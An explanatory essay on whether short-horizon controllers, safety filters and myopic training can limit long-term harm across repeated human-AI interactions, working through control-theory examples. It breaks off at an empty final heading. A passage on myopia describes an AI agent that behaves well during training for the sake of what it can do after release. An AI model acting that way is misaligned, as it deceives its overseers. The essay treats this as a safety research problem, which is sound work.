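# Can short-horizon controllers limit long-term risks in repeated interactions with AI systems?

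## The question and the concepts it needs

A controller is anything that chooses or corrects a system's actions based on what it observes. Examples include a thermostat, the braking software in a car, and a program that checks a chatbot's replies before the user reads them. Many controllers look only a few steps ahead because the number of possible futures grows quickly with each added step, and because a person can check a short plan more easily than a long one. But many harms take far longer to develop, some over hundreds of separate interactions. Control theorists faced this problem in aircraft and robots, and AI safety researchers now face it in chatbots and software agents.

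Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with her mathematics homework every evening for a school year. Each time, the answers are right, she finishes on time, and she rates the conversation highly. A reviewer who read any one of these conversations would approve it. But when she sits the exam in June without the chatbot, she can't do the problems.

The student is invented, but Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review evidence for the pattern. People who use AI to bridge a gap in their skills can end up with a false sense of competence, and a year-long study of cancer specialists found early gains in productivity alongside a gradual loss of expertise. They claim only that the way developers train chatbots makes these problems worse, not that it causes all of them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call such effects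 longitudinal, meaning that they become more pronounced, or only appear at all, as the interaction goes on. Their example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts to a chatbot. A reviewer can learn more from a trend over many sessions than from one mention in one session.

The student's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first, about short observations, is whether anyone could have predicted what happened in June from a few evenings in October. The second, about short planning, is whether a controller that looked only one reply ahead could have prevented the failure even without that prediction. The third is what changes because the student changes. By March she has practised less and relies on the chatbot more, so the October evenings are no longer typical of her evenings. We call this adaptation, meaning a change in how a person, an AI system or a controller behaves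 from one encounter to the next, caused by earlier encounters.

A good answer to one of these can leave the others open. A driver may foresee a collision and be unable to stop, or avoid one she didn't foresee. If she never drives too fast to stop within the stretch of road she can see, she won't hit a stationary queue round the bend, even if she doesn't know whether there is one. A controller can also work in every early encounter and fail later because people learn. In a driving experiment in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 45 people online and 10 in person each drove a simulated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and on a roundabout, next to an autonomous car that chose its moves to make them yield. They yielded at first but stopped yielding over time. According to the later *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over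 Long-Term Interaction* (2025), the online drivers came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while other drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them. According to both papers, some of this change may be due to people getting better at the simulator. Whatever the cause, the controller would have looked successful if the test had ended after the first few drives.

### States, horizons and safe sets

Most of the vocabulary fits a car that drives towards stopped traffic, an example from Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*.

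The *state* of a system is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, defines it more strictly as the information from the history that is necessary and sufficient to compute costs, constraints and the next transition. For the car, speed and distance to the queue are enough. An *observation* is what the controller receives, and it can leave out much of the state. A car can measure its speed, but a chatbot receives only the user's words, even though the state of a conversation includes her beliefs and intentions. The student's messages may not reveal how much algebra she has retained. An *action* is whatever the controller can choose at a given moment, such as how hard to brake or which sentence to send.

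A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in an interaction, such as one drive from the garage to the office. An *episode* is one bounded interaction (a drive, a task, a conversation) after which the situation resets, though often only partly. For example, the car is back in its garage in the evening, but the drivers who encountered it remember how it behaved.

The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps that a controller considers when it chooses an action. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second and its brakes can reduce that by at most 6 metres per second every second. It then needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Suppose also that the queue is 60 metres away and the controller has a horizon of one second, which covers about 30 metres of road. The controller finds no collision within its horizon, whatever action it tries, even though the crash is already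 unavoidable.

A horizon of five seconds would have been enough for this car. Planning further ahead sometimes works, but in general no fixed horizon is long enough. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), a paper about choosing scientific experiments, shows how to defeat any planner in a certain short-sighted class by constructing a problem that requires a chain of steps one longer than the planner's horizon. The class excludes planners that assign a separate value to what lies beyond the horizon, an exception control theorists have long relied on.

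What they attach is a *value function*, which gives for each state the long-run cost, reward or probability of safety to be expected from there on. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the usual form is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The equation includes only one step explicitly, and V(s′) accounts for the rewards after that step.

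A safety value takes a minimum over time instead of a sum. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety value of a state as the smallest future margin from failure under the best possible control. For the car, this is the distance to the queue minus the stopping distance. At 90 metres the value is 90 − 75 = 15, since full braking leaves the car 15 metres short of the queue. At 60 metres it is −15.

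The states where this value is zero or more form an *invariant set*, which a suitably controlled system never has to leave. When a car brakes fully, its remaining distance and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. The larger set of states where the car hasn't crashed yet is not invariant, because it includes the position at 60 metres, where a crash is already unavoidable. A short-horizon planner can use this distinction by requiring every plan to end in a state with a known safe continuation, which is called a terminal constraint.

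A *safety filter* allows a proposed action if it meets a safety condition and otherwise replaces it. The proposals come from a *nominal controller*, which is designed to carry out the task and may not account for safety. In the car, the filter leaves the driving software's actions unchanged while the safety value is positive and applies the brakes when the value reaches zero. The filter needs to check only the current state or the next one, yet it protects the car for the whole drive.

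This approach has two limitations. First, someone must compute the value function in advance, and the work grows steeply with the number of variables in the state. Powell estimated that, with a plain lookup table, a problem with three variables easily takes a week or a month, and one with four can take a year. For large states, Wang and colleagues recommend learned approximations. The second limitation matters more when people are involved. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter of this kind keeps a human–AI interaction out of the states that the AI system would classify as failures, provided that the interaction starts in a safe state and the person's behaviour stays within the bounds that the designers assumed. The proof no longer applies if people adapt and their behaviour moves outside those bounds.

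### Two meanings of "myopic"

The word "myopic" has two different meanings in this literature. In control theory it usually describes a controller that supervises another system. A *myopic controller* has a planning horizon much shorter than the time over which the harm develops, like the one-second controller in the car. The system it supervises can plan over any horizon. For example, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) allows the nominal controller to be a neural network that nobody can inspect, and adds a scheme that corrects its output by evaluating only the immediate future.

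In AI alignment, "myopic" more often describes how a developer trains the AI system itself. *Myopic training* reinforces each action only by the reward given for that action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) expresses this by setting the discount factor γ to 0 in the Bellman equation, which removes the term for future reward, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. The aim is for training to give the system no incentive to set up later gains. It is disputed whether such training produces a system that ignores the future, and *MONA* itself notes that language models trained to predict one word fragment at a time still produce coherent paragraphs.

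*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a toy problem. An agent can press a button that earns it 1 point in the current episode but loses it 10 in the next. If it presses in every one of 100 episodes, it gains 100 points and loses 990. A controller meant to limit long-term harm should not press. The essay's goal, however, is an agent that reliably presses, because one that gives up a point now for more points later might also behave well during training for the sake of what it can do after release. The essay uses refusal to press as a stand-in for that kind of deception. Short-sightedness is therefore a handicap in work on controllers but the goal in work on myopic agents, and evidence that it works in one sense doesn't carry over to the other.

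Denton and colleagues use "myopia" in another sense when they criticize developers for "alignment myopia", which means training chatbots on what pleases users in the moment. This sense concerns the choice of reward rather than the number of steps over which a system pursues it.

### How safe-looking steps become long-term harm

The simplest route is accumulation. If each encounter carries a probability p of harm, and the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one harmful encounter among N is

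1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000 this comes to about 63%, so a risk that looks negligible in any one encounter is more likely than not to cause harm over the series. Short tests are also likely to miss it. A tester who runs 100 encounters at this level of risk has a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without harm to rule out a risk of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

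The same arithmetic applies within a single run of a noisy system. Wang, Jing and colleagues point out that even if a controller keeps the system inside its safe region with high probability at every instant, the risk that the system leaves at some point can still grow over time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the true risk can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose one copy of an AI system in a thousand has a defect that causes harm in every encounter, and the other copies never cause harm. The average risk per encounter is still 0.001, but a user who stays with one randomly chosen copy for 1,000 encounters has a 0.1% chance of being harmed, where the formula gives 63%. Without the assumption, (1 − p)^N becomes the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of harm in encounter i given that none has happened before. This version is exact,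 but it requires knowing how the risk changes from one encounter to the next.

Harm can also come from one early action that leads to a state with no safe way out, as with the car at 60 metres. This requires no randomness, and the decisive action may look harmless when it is taken. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and a little later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. To prevent this, the chatbot needed to specify a microwave-safe bowl when it first mentioned one. A low p, even one supported by a thousand good runs with other children and other bowls, doesn't make this bowl any safer.

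The remaining route is through the changes that repeated encounters cause in the people and systems involved. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general mechanism, in which an algorithm's outputs alter the distribution of its later inputs. For example, a news service that recommends inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. Such changes can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm teaches drivers to keep their distance.

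When the change is for the worse, it changes the probabilities in the product above. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) simulates encounters between human drivers and automated vehicles that always give way. In one setting, the risk per encounter is 0.00078 if the human driver is also cautious and 0.00109 if the driver has learned to push ahead. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one harmful event is 54% with the cautious driver and 66% with the driver who pushes ahead, although the vehicle follows the same rule in both cases.

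## Predictive control with a short horizon, in one run and over repeated runs

Much of what engineers know about short planning horizons comes from model predictive control (MPC), a method widely used in industry. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, divide it into three steps. First, the controller measures the current state and uses a model of the system to compute the N actions that minimize a cost function over the next N steps. Second, it selects the first of those actions. Third, it applies that action to the real system, then measures again and makes a new plan. For example, a heating controller that plans six hours ahead makes a plan at noon that runs until six o'clock, and at one o'clock replaces it with a plan that runs until seven.

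Engineers would rather plan over the system's whole future, but long plans take a lot of computation, so they look for the shortest planning horizon, N, that still keeps the system under control.

### A system that doubles at every step

A system with a single number x as its state is enough to show what can go wrong. At each step

x_next = 2x + u

where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and the system is safe as long as |x| is at most 10. If the controller does nothing, x doubles. It can push back, but only by 1 per step.

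From x = 4, the strongest push gives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, which looks safe. But from 7 the strongest push gives 13, and a weaker push at either step gives a higher value. Once the system is at 4, no sequence of pushes can keep it safe, but a one-step plan doesn't show this because it ends at 7.

A longer plan would have caught this case, but there are others it would miss. Under the strongest push, the state after k steps is

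x_k = 1 + (x_0 − 1) · 2^k

so the distance from 1 doubles every time. From x = 1.01 the state reaches 6.12 after nine steps and 11.24 after ten. The first unavoidable violation comes at step 10, and a nine-step plan contains nothing wrong. In general, an N-step plan can stay within the limits from any start up to 1 + 9/2^N. That is 5.5 for one step, 3.25 for two and about 1.018 for nine. Each extra step halves the range of doomed states that pass the check, but some remain for every N.

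If the state is between −1 and 1, the controller can choose u = −x, which gives 2x − x = x and keeps the state where it is indefinitely. Every state outside this interval eventually leaves the safe region whatever the controller does, so the interval |x| ≤ 1 is the largest invariant set.

A controller that plans only one step stays safe forever if it starts with |x| ≤ 1 and has the terminal constraint that the next state must also satisfy |x| ≤ 1. From any state in this interval, the permitted action u = −x meets the constraint. The next state is then also in the interval, so the same reasoning applies at every step. From x = 1.01, no permitted action meets the constraint, so the controller can only raise an alarm, ten steps before the violation.

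The terminal constraint matters most when pursuing the task moves the system towards its limits. Suppose the controller earns x points at each step, plans two steps ahead and requires only that both planned states stay at or below 10. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, then 3, then 5.5, and each plan along the way respects the limit. But from 5.5, the lowest states it can reach are 10 and then 19, so it has no acceptable plan. Pannek and Worthmann call this a dead end. The one-step controller with the terminal constraint moves from 0 to 1 and stays there with u = −1. It earns less in the first few steps, but it always has an acceptable plan.

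Engineers often also add a *terminal cost*, an estimate of the value function at the state where the plan ends, so that the plan accounts for costs incurred after that point. If the terminal cost and the model are both exact, a one-step planner chooses the same actions as an infinite-horizon planner.

The invariant set for this system is easy to find by hand. For a nonlinear system with several variables, Pannek and Worthmann describe the computation as hard, though methods exist. Control theorists have therefore also asked what a short plan can achieve with nothing added at its end.

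### How long a plan must be without a terminal constraint

In these results, the controller has a slightly different aim, which is to bring the system to a resting point and keep it there at low total cost. Each step has a cost ℓ(x, u), which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere.

Pannek and Worthmann exclude dead ends by assuming that the permitted states already form an invariant set, meaning that every permitted state has an action that leads to another permitted state. For the doubling system, the region |x| ≤ 1 meets this condition and the region |x| ≤ 10 does not. So someone still has to know an invariant set, even though it no longer appears in the plan. Under this assumption, the theory gives the plan length needed to reach the resting point and the cost of reaching it.

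Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, start from a controllability condition. Let V_i(x) be the lowest cost that any i-step plan can achieve from state x. The condition says that there are numbers γ_i such that, for every permitted state,

V_i(x) ≤ γ_i · min over u of ℓ(x, u)

Roughly, a state with a low cost now must also allow a low total cost over the next i steps. The numbers γ_i determine a single number α, which is at most 1. If α is positive, the total cost of running the system with short plans forever is at most 1/α times the cost of the ideal infinite plan, and under mild further conditions the system converges to its resting point. With α = 0.5, for example, the short-horizon controller's total cost is at most twice the ideal. If the γ_i are bounded, α approaches 1 as N grows.

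The doubling system shows that this result is useful but conservative. Suppose the cost is x² + u² and the system starts from x = 0.5, where a good plan stays within the limits on u. Grüne and colleagues count the present step as the first of the N steps.

- With N = 1 the plan includes only the present cost. The cheapest action is to do nothing, so x doubles and passes 10 on the fifth step.
- With N = 2 the best action is u = −x. The state stays at 0.5 for ever, and the controller pays for that at every step.
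- With N = 3 the best action is u = −1.5x. The state halves each time, and the total cost is only 2.3% above the ideal.

Here a horizon of three is enough. But if we put this system's γ_i (1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on, approaching 4.24) into the formula, α becomes positive only at N = 6, and even then the guarantee allows a cost 13 times the ideal. A positive α is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

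Pannek and Worthmann found the same gap in a linear system with two variables. With N = 3, a typical run went quickly to the resting point, yet the test for a positive α failed for some of the 128 starting points they tried. When they required progress over every two steps instead of every step, the test succeeded for all 128.

How fast does the guaranteed horizon grow as the system gets harder to control? Suppose all the γ_i are at most M. Grüne and colleagues show that a controller which replans after every step is stable if

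N ≥ 2 + ln(M − 1) / (ln M − ln(M − 1))

which grows like M ln M. For M = 10 this gives a horizon of 23, and for M = 100 a horizon of 460. M depends on how the engineer writes the cost as well as on the system, and a better choice of cost can lower it.

The horizon can be shorter if the controller carries out half of each plan before it replans. For even N, the condition becomes

N ≥ 2 ln 2 / (ln M − ln(M − 1))

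which grows only in proportion to M, at about 1.39 M. The two horizons fall from 23 to 14 and from 460 to 138. In the doubling system the guarantee still begins at N = 6, but the cost it allows drops from 13 times the ideal to less than 3 times.

Applying several steps of each plan before replanning can make a controller's stability easier to guarantee. The guarantee requires progress each time the controller replans, so replanning less often allows for plans that make matters worse before they make them better. Grüne and colleagues consider a case in which the cost at step n can be as much as 3 · (2/3)^n times the lowest possible current cost. The guarantee then needs a planning horizon of N = 18 steps with replanning at every step, but only N = 12 with the best choice of how many steps of each plan to apply. They also simulated balancing a pendulum upright on a cart, with N = 70 steps of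 0.05 seconds. They could confirm stability when the controller applied 12 to 47 steps of each plan, but not when it applied 11 or fewer.

Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2012), in *Predictive Control Algorithms*, found a similar reduction for a model of an electrical generator. The shortest horizon for which they could guarantee stability fell from 2.6 units of time to 1.25 when the controller applied half of each plan. They also proved that for any fixed horizon the guarantee disappears if the interval between plans becomes short enough.

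A controller ignores new measurements while it carries out a plan, so replanning less often leaves disturbances uncorrected for longer. In the doubling system, a small uncorrected disturbance grows 32-fold in five steps. Braun and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that checks, while the system runs, whether the first step of the new plan already makes enough progress. If it does, the controller applies that step and replans. If it doesn't, the controller commits to a longer piece of the plan. On the generator with a horizon of 1.25, the algorithm never needed the longer piece and replanned every 0.05 units of time. Even a horizon of 0.25 was enough at every state they tested, provided the controller could follow a plan for up to four steps. They tested only a grid of states in a simulation, so the results show how cautious the general formula is but don't replace it.

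### When a longer horizon does not help

Everything so far assumes the model is right. Suppose the doubling system really multiplies x by 2.1 while the controller's model uses 2. The true invariant set is then |x| ≤ 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A controller set to hold the state at 1 moves it to 1.1 instead, and even with the strongest push from then on, the state passes 10 on the seventh step. Planning further ahead with the same model wouldn't have helped, because under that model the state 1 is safe at any horizon.

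An engineer who knows only that the multiplier lies between 2 and 2.1 can still protect the system with a controller that plans only one step ahead. She can shrink the terminal set to |x| ≤ 0.9 and require the next state to stay inside it whether the multiplier is 2 or 2.1. At x = 0.9 this takes a push of 0.99, just within the limit.

*Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2023) studies the same problem for costs instead of safety. It covers linear systems with quadratic costs and no limits on states or actions. The controller uses an approximate model and an approximate terminal cost. A longer horizon reduces the effect of errors in the terminal cost, which the controller uses only to account for what happens after the plan, but increases the effect of errors in the model, because the controller computes each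 predicted state from the previous one and the errors carry over.

They derive an upper bound on the extra cost that contains both effects. In many cases the bound is lowest with a horizon of one step if the model is less accurate than the terminal cost, and with an infinite horizon if the terminal cost is less accurate. Even when an infinite horizon gives the lowest bound, a finite one comes close to the ideal, as long as it exceeds the number of steps the controller needs to move the system from any state to any other. A controller that improves its model from data while it runs can start with a short horizon and lengthen it in proportion to the logarithm of time.

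The bound covers the worst model within a given error, and Shi and colleagues recommend it more for qualitative insight than for setting the horizon of a particular machine. It still suggests that a short horizon may be the better choice when the model is poor and the terminal cost is good, even with unlimited computing power. This contradicts the common assumption that a short horizon is always a concession to limited computing power.

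### Turning completed runs into a terminal set

A good terminal set and a good terminal cost are therefore valuable, but someone has to find them. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) get both from experience. They consider a system that repeats one task, always going from the same starting state to the same resting point. A race car repeating a manoeuvre would be an example.

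Suppose one run has succeeded. Every state along the way is then a state from which success is possible, because the system did succeed from there. The record also contains the actions that led to the end and what they cost. So the controller can use the states from all earlier successful runs as its terminal set S. As its terminal cost Q(x) it can use the lowest cost that any of those runs went on to pay from state x. In each new run it repeatedly chooses N actions to minimise

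h(x_0, u_0) + … + h(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + Q(x_N), with x_N in S

where h is the cost of a single step. It applies the first action and replans, as in ordinary predictive control.

Rosolia and Borrelli prove that this controller always has a valid plan. At the start of a run, it can copy the first N actions of an earlier successful run, which form a valid plan because they lead to a recorded state. Now suppose that at some step it has a valid plan ending in a recorded state s. After applying the first action, it can keep the remaining actions and add the one that the earlier run took at s. This new plan is valid because it ends in the state that came after s in the record, which is also in S. The same argument applies at each later step until the run ends.

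A similar argument, which also doesn't need a long horizon, shows that no run has a higher cost than the one before. The controller can always copy the previous run, so the cost of its first plan in a new run is at most the cost of the previous run. After each action, it can still follow the rest of its old plan at the same cost as before, so the cost of the new plan is no higher than that. Adding up the steps shows that the cost of the whole run is at most that of its first plan, and therefore at most that of the previous run.

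In the first test, the state was a position and a velocity, both bounded, and the controller planned N = 4 steps ahead. A simple controller made the initial run, which had a cost of 57.20. The learning controller's first run lowered the cost to 49.93, which was 99.8% of the total improvement. Its second run lowered the cost to 49.92, and later runs barely changed it. The final trajectory was almost identical to the exact solution of the infinite-horizon problem.

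In the second test, a simulated car had to get past an obstacle and stop at a target in as few steps as possible. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. A conventional solver that planned all 16 steps at once, starting from the last trajectory, found nothing better nearby. For problems like this one, which can have several locally best solutions, the theory guarantees at most a local optimum.

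A controller that does no worse than on its last run may also do no better, and here the horizon does matter. Suppose the doubling system must get from 0.9 to 0 in as few steps as possible, and the first run took five steps, through 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.15. A learning controller with N = 1 must land on a recorded state at every step. The lowest state it can reach from 0.9 is 0.8, so the only useful recorded state within reach is 0.85. The controller is limited in the same way at each later state, so it repeats the first run forever. With N = 4, it finds the route through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on its first attempt and finishes in the minimum of four steps. Both controllers are equally safe, since every recorded state lies inside the interval |x| ≤ 1, although nobody had to calculate that interval.

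Each plan also takes a lot of computation, because it must end exactly on a recorded state and the computer has to search through these separate points. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017) remove this difficulty for linear systems in a second paper with the same main title, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*. If two recorded states are safe in a linear system with convex limits, every state on the line between them is safe too, because the controller can mix the two recorded actions in the same proportion. The terminal set can therefore include everything between the recorded states. Rosolia and Borrelli report that this reduces computation by several orders of magnitude. They also prove that, with N greater than 1 and a convex cost, if the runs settle on a fixed trajectory, it is the best one overall.

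### What the learning controller assumes

The method needs a successful first run. Rosolia and Borrelli point out that this is often easy to arrange, for example by driving a race car round the track very slowly. It's harder when caution doesn't help, or when nobody can tell at the end of a run whether it did harm. The proofs also require the starting state, the limits and the cost function to stay the same from run to run, and the model to predict the next state exactly.

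*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli, 2019) relaxes the last condition by allowing random disturbances of limited size. The recorded states are then no longer a safe set by themselves, because the same action in the same state can lead to a new state if the disturbance differs. For example, getting through a bend at 80 kilometres per hour on a still day doesn't show that the same speed is safe in a crosswind.

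Their solution is for the controller to store, along with each state in a run, all the states that its plan could have led to from there under any permitted disturbance, up to N steps ahead. It adds these to the terminal set, together with all the states between them. Each plan then has to specify how to respond to disturbances as they occur, because a fixed list of actions would no longer be enough.

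This makes a short horizon almost necessary. In the paper's example, the disturbance can shift both position and velocity by up to 0.1, so the extreme cases are the four corners of a square. Each further planning step can multiply the number of corner cases by four, so three steps give up to 64 and ten would give up to about a million. The length of the task doesn't add to this growth.

With N = 3, the cost fell from 863.42 in the initial run to 827.96 in the next, and settled at 827.94 by the fourth run of the learning controller. These figures are for the system without disturbances, the case the cost guarantee covers. In a separate test, the controller began each run from a state at the edge of what it could handle, and the safe set grew until it reached the limits on the state. The controller then completed 100 simulated runs with random disturbances, all of which stayed within the limits.

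Once the record was large enough, Rosolia and colleagues could largely replace planning with a second controller that only combines stored actions. In 1,000 simulations from random states in the safe set, it always reached the target region. It took about 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4.6 seconds for the planning controller. On the control objective, where lower is better, it averaged 80, compared with 77.1 for the planning controller.

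The remaining assumption is that the system doesn't change from one run to the next. In the doubling system, with the five-step record that begins at 0.9, the multiplier might rise from 2 to 2.1 between runs. The one-step learning controller would still repeat its recorded first action, a push of 0.95, but the state would go to 0.94 instead of 0.85. That is outside the true invariant set, so no sequence of actions could keep the state within the limits for ever. The controller's model would still predict that the state could return to the recorded value of 0.9, but the action chosen to do this would take it to 0.994. The controller would fail to find a valid plan only at that point. The start at 0.9 was still safe under the new multiplier, because a full push would have kept the state below 0.9.

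The robust version could have handled this change if its designer had allowed for it. Near the resting point, the higher multiplier has the same effect as a disturbance of at most 0.1, so a controller built for disturbances of that size would have kept the state within 0.9. But if disturbances could exceed 1, the largest push the controller can make, or if the noise had no upper limit, no interval would be safe.

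Rosolia and Borrelli's list of applications shows how easily the assumption can fail. It includes walking with an exoskeleton, and they note that the wearer's input can change with each repetition. Their proofs cover that case only if the model already predicts the wearer's input. If the wearer starts to lean on the exoskeleton because it held her up last time, the recorded runs no longer match how she walks.

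## A one-step rule that limits long-term risk in a noisy system

The robust controller in the last section relied on disturbances having a known maximum size. Gaussian noise, the most common model of random disturbance, has no maximum, so no bounded region is safe forever. Wang and colleagues, whose work on myopically verifiable certificates came up in the first section, therefore aim to keep the probability of long-term safety above a chosen level rather than keep the state inside a set. Their controller does this by evaluating only the present instant.

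### Why safety in the next instant is not enough

Their main example has a single number x as its state. It starts at x = 3 and is safe as long as x is at least 1. Time runs continuously, and over a short time Δt the state changes by

(f + g·u)·Δt + a Gaussian shock with standard deviation σ√Δt

where f is the system's own drift, u is the control, g is the strength of the control's effect, and σ = 2 is the strength of the noise.

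An obvious rule is to slow down near the boundary. Stochastic control barrier functions, an established method, limit how fast the distance to the boundary, x − 1, may shrink on average. Suppose the limit per unit of time equals the distance itself, and the controller always lets the distance shrink at that limit. Without noise, x follows the curve 1 + 2e^(−t), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the system stays safe forever even though the controller checks only the present rate of change.

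With noise, the average of many runs still follows that curve, but individual runs scatter on both sides of it. Although the controller satisfies the rule at every instant, the chance that a run has never crossed the boundary is 42% after one unit of time, 15% after two, and 0.005% after ten.

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021), the first version of this work, gives two reasons: a rule about the average does not limit the spread around it, and small risks accumulate, as described in the first section. Stricter rules help with the spread. One requires the slowing-down condition to hold with high probability, and another limits the average of the worst outcomes at the next step, but neither limits the total risk over a long run. A controller could instead simulate the long run before every decision, but it would need many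 simulations to find a rare accident.

### A rule about the probability of staying safe

Let F(x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, stays safe throughout the next H units of time. This is a value function, like those in the first section, and H can be much longer than any plan the controller makes. With one state variable and a window of fixed length, the expected rate of change of F under control u is

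D_F = F′(x)·(f + g·u) + ½σ²·F″(x)

The first term is the effect of drift and control, and the second is the effect of noise. F levels off towards 1 as x moves away from danger, so a shock towards the boundary lowers F more than an equal shock away from the boundary raises it. Noise in this region therefore lowers F on average.

The controller may take any action that satisfies

D_F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

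where ε is the acceptable risk and α is an increasing function, in the simplest case multiplication by a positive constant. With ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, F may fall by up to 0.09 per unit of time when it stands at 0.99, and by up to 0.05 when it stands at 0.95. At 0.9 it may not fall at all. At 0.8 it has to rise by at least 0.1 per unit of time. Wang and colleagues call this probabilistic invariance, because it does for the values of F what an invariant set does for states.

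Because u appears in D_F only multiplied by a number, a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the nominal controller's action. The controller can also plan several steps ahead, as in predictive control, and apply the rule only to the first step. The planning horizon can then be much shorter than H.

But someone has to compute F before the system runs, which is most of the work. If F describes a particular controller, an engineer can simulate many runs and count the safe ones. Importance sampling lets her reuse runs simulated with a different controller, by weighting each run by how much more or less likely it would be under the new one. If F describes the best possible controller, she can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the window. Both calculations become hard when there are many state variables, as with the value functions in the first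 section.

Estimates of F also have to be very accurate, because the rule uses F's slope and curvature. In the simulations, each estimate came from 10,000 sampled runs, which gives a standard error of only 0.003 at F = 0.9. But if an engineer estimates the curvature from three such values at points 0.1 apart, each with its own samples, the standard error in D_F is about 1.5, far larger than the rates the rule uses, such as 0.05. Wang and colleagues recognized this problem in 2021 and showed that F satisfies a differential equation of a well-studied kind, which engineers can use to smooth the estimates.

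### Why the average stays above the threshold

The theorem has two main conditions. F must be above 1 − ε at the start, and the controller must satisfy the rule at all times. Let m(t) be the average of F over all possible runs at time t. The theorem shows that m never falls below 1 − ε.

The proof first uses a standard result, Dynkin's formula, by which the rate of change of m equals the average of D_F over the runs. The rule puts a lower limit on D_F in every run, so it also puts one on the average. If α is multiplication by a constant a, this gives

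m′(t) ≥ −a·(m(t) − (1 − ε))

When m is at or below 1 − ε, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so m can't be falling. Since m started above 1 − ε, it could only end up below by reaching that level and continuing to fall, which the inequality rules out. The proof also covers concave functions α with α(0) ≤ 0. The average of α(F − (1 − ε)) is then at most α(m − (1 − ε)), by Jensen's inequality, and the rest of the argument is the same.

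The result is about an average over runs. If 90 out of 100 runs have F = 1 and the other 10 have F = 0, then m is 0.9 and the theorem's conclusion holds, even though those 10 runs are certain to fail.

F also depends on which controller is assumed to run for the rest of the window. Wang and colleagues allow two choices, the nominal controller alone or the nominal controller with its corrections. The second choice is circular because the corrections depend on F, so the simple way to compute F in advance is to assume the nominal controller alone. The theorem then guarantees that if someone switched the corrections off at any given moment, the system would have at least a 1 − ε chance of staying safe for the rest of the window. Leaving the corrections on should be safer still, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

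The window can have a fixed length H and move forward with time, or it can end at a fixed time, so that only H − t remains at time t. In the text of the later paper, the first is the "fixed" horizon and the second the "receding" one, but equation (28) swaps the two. The text matches both the 2021 version and a later equation in the same paper, so (28) is probably a misprint. It could mislead anyone who implements the method, especially since engineers usually call a window that moves forward "receding". The simulations use the fixed-length window.

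### Two simulations, one with a trap

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with the three rules described above. They set H = 10 and ε = 0.1, started the system at x = 3, and had each controller choose an action every 0.1 units of time. In the first test, each controller always took the riskiest action its rule allowed, which shows how much protection the rule itself gives. Over 100 runs, the new rule kept the average of F close to 0.9, while the other three let it fall well below that. Of those three, the rule about the worst outcomes did best and the rule about the average did worst.

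In the second system, the control stops working when x is 1.5 or less, and the drift there carries the state towards the unsafe region. A state of 1.5 is still safe, but by then it is usually too late to prevent a failure, as it was for the car 60 metres from the queue. Over 50 runs, the new rule kept the average of F close to 0.8, while under the three other rules it ended at 0. Those three use only the distance to the boundary at 1, so they let the state drift to 1.5 or below. F also accounts for the loss of control there, because runs that get that low usually become unsafe.

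A further test used a nominal controller that pulls x towards 0, which is unsafe. Each rule intervened only when the controller's proposed action violated that rule. The new rule again had the largest share of safe runs in both systems.

Wang and colleagues claim only that the other rules fail with the settings they tried. More cautious settings would have kept the state further from the boundary, and an engineer who knew about the trap could have moved the boundary to 1.5. But none of the three rules has a setting that represents the chance of harm over ten units of time, so the engineer would have to find the right setting by trial and error.

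The reported values of F near 0.9 can't be for the nominal controller, although the paper says that F in the simulations assumes this controller continues. The nominal controller pulls x towards 0, and from x = 3 it has less than a 1% chance of keeping x above 1 for ten units of time. The theorem requires a chance of more than 90% at the start. It isn't clear which controller the reported values are for.

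### Why 0.8 and not 0.9

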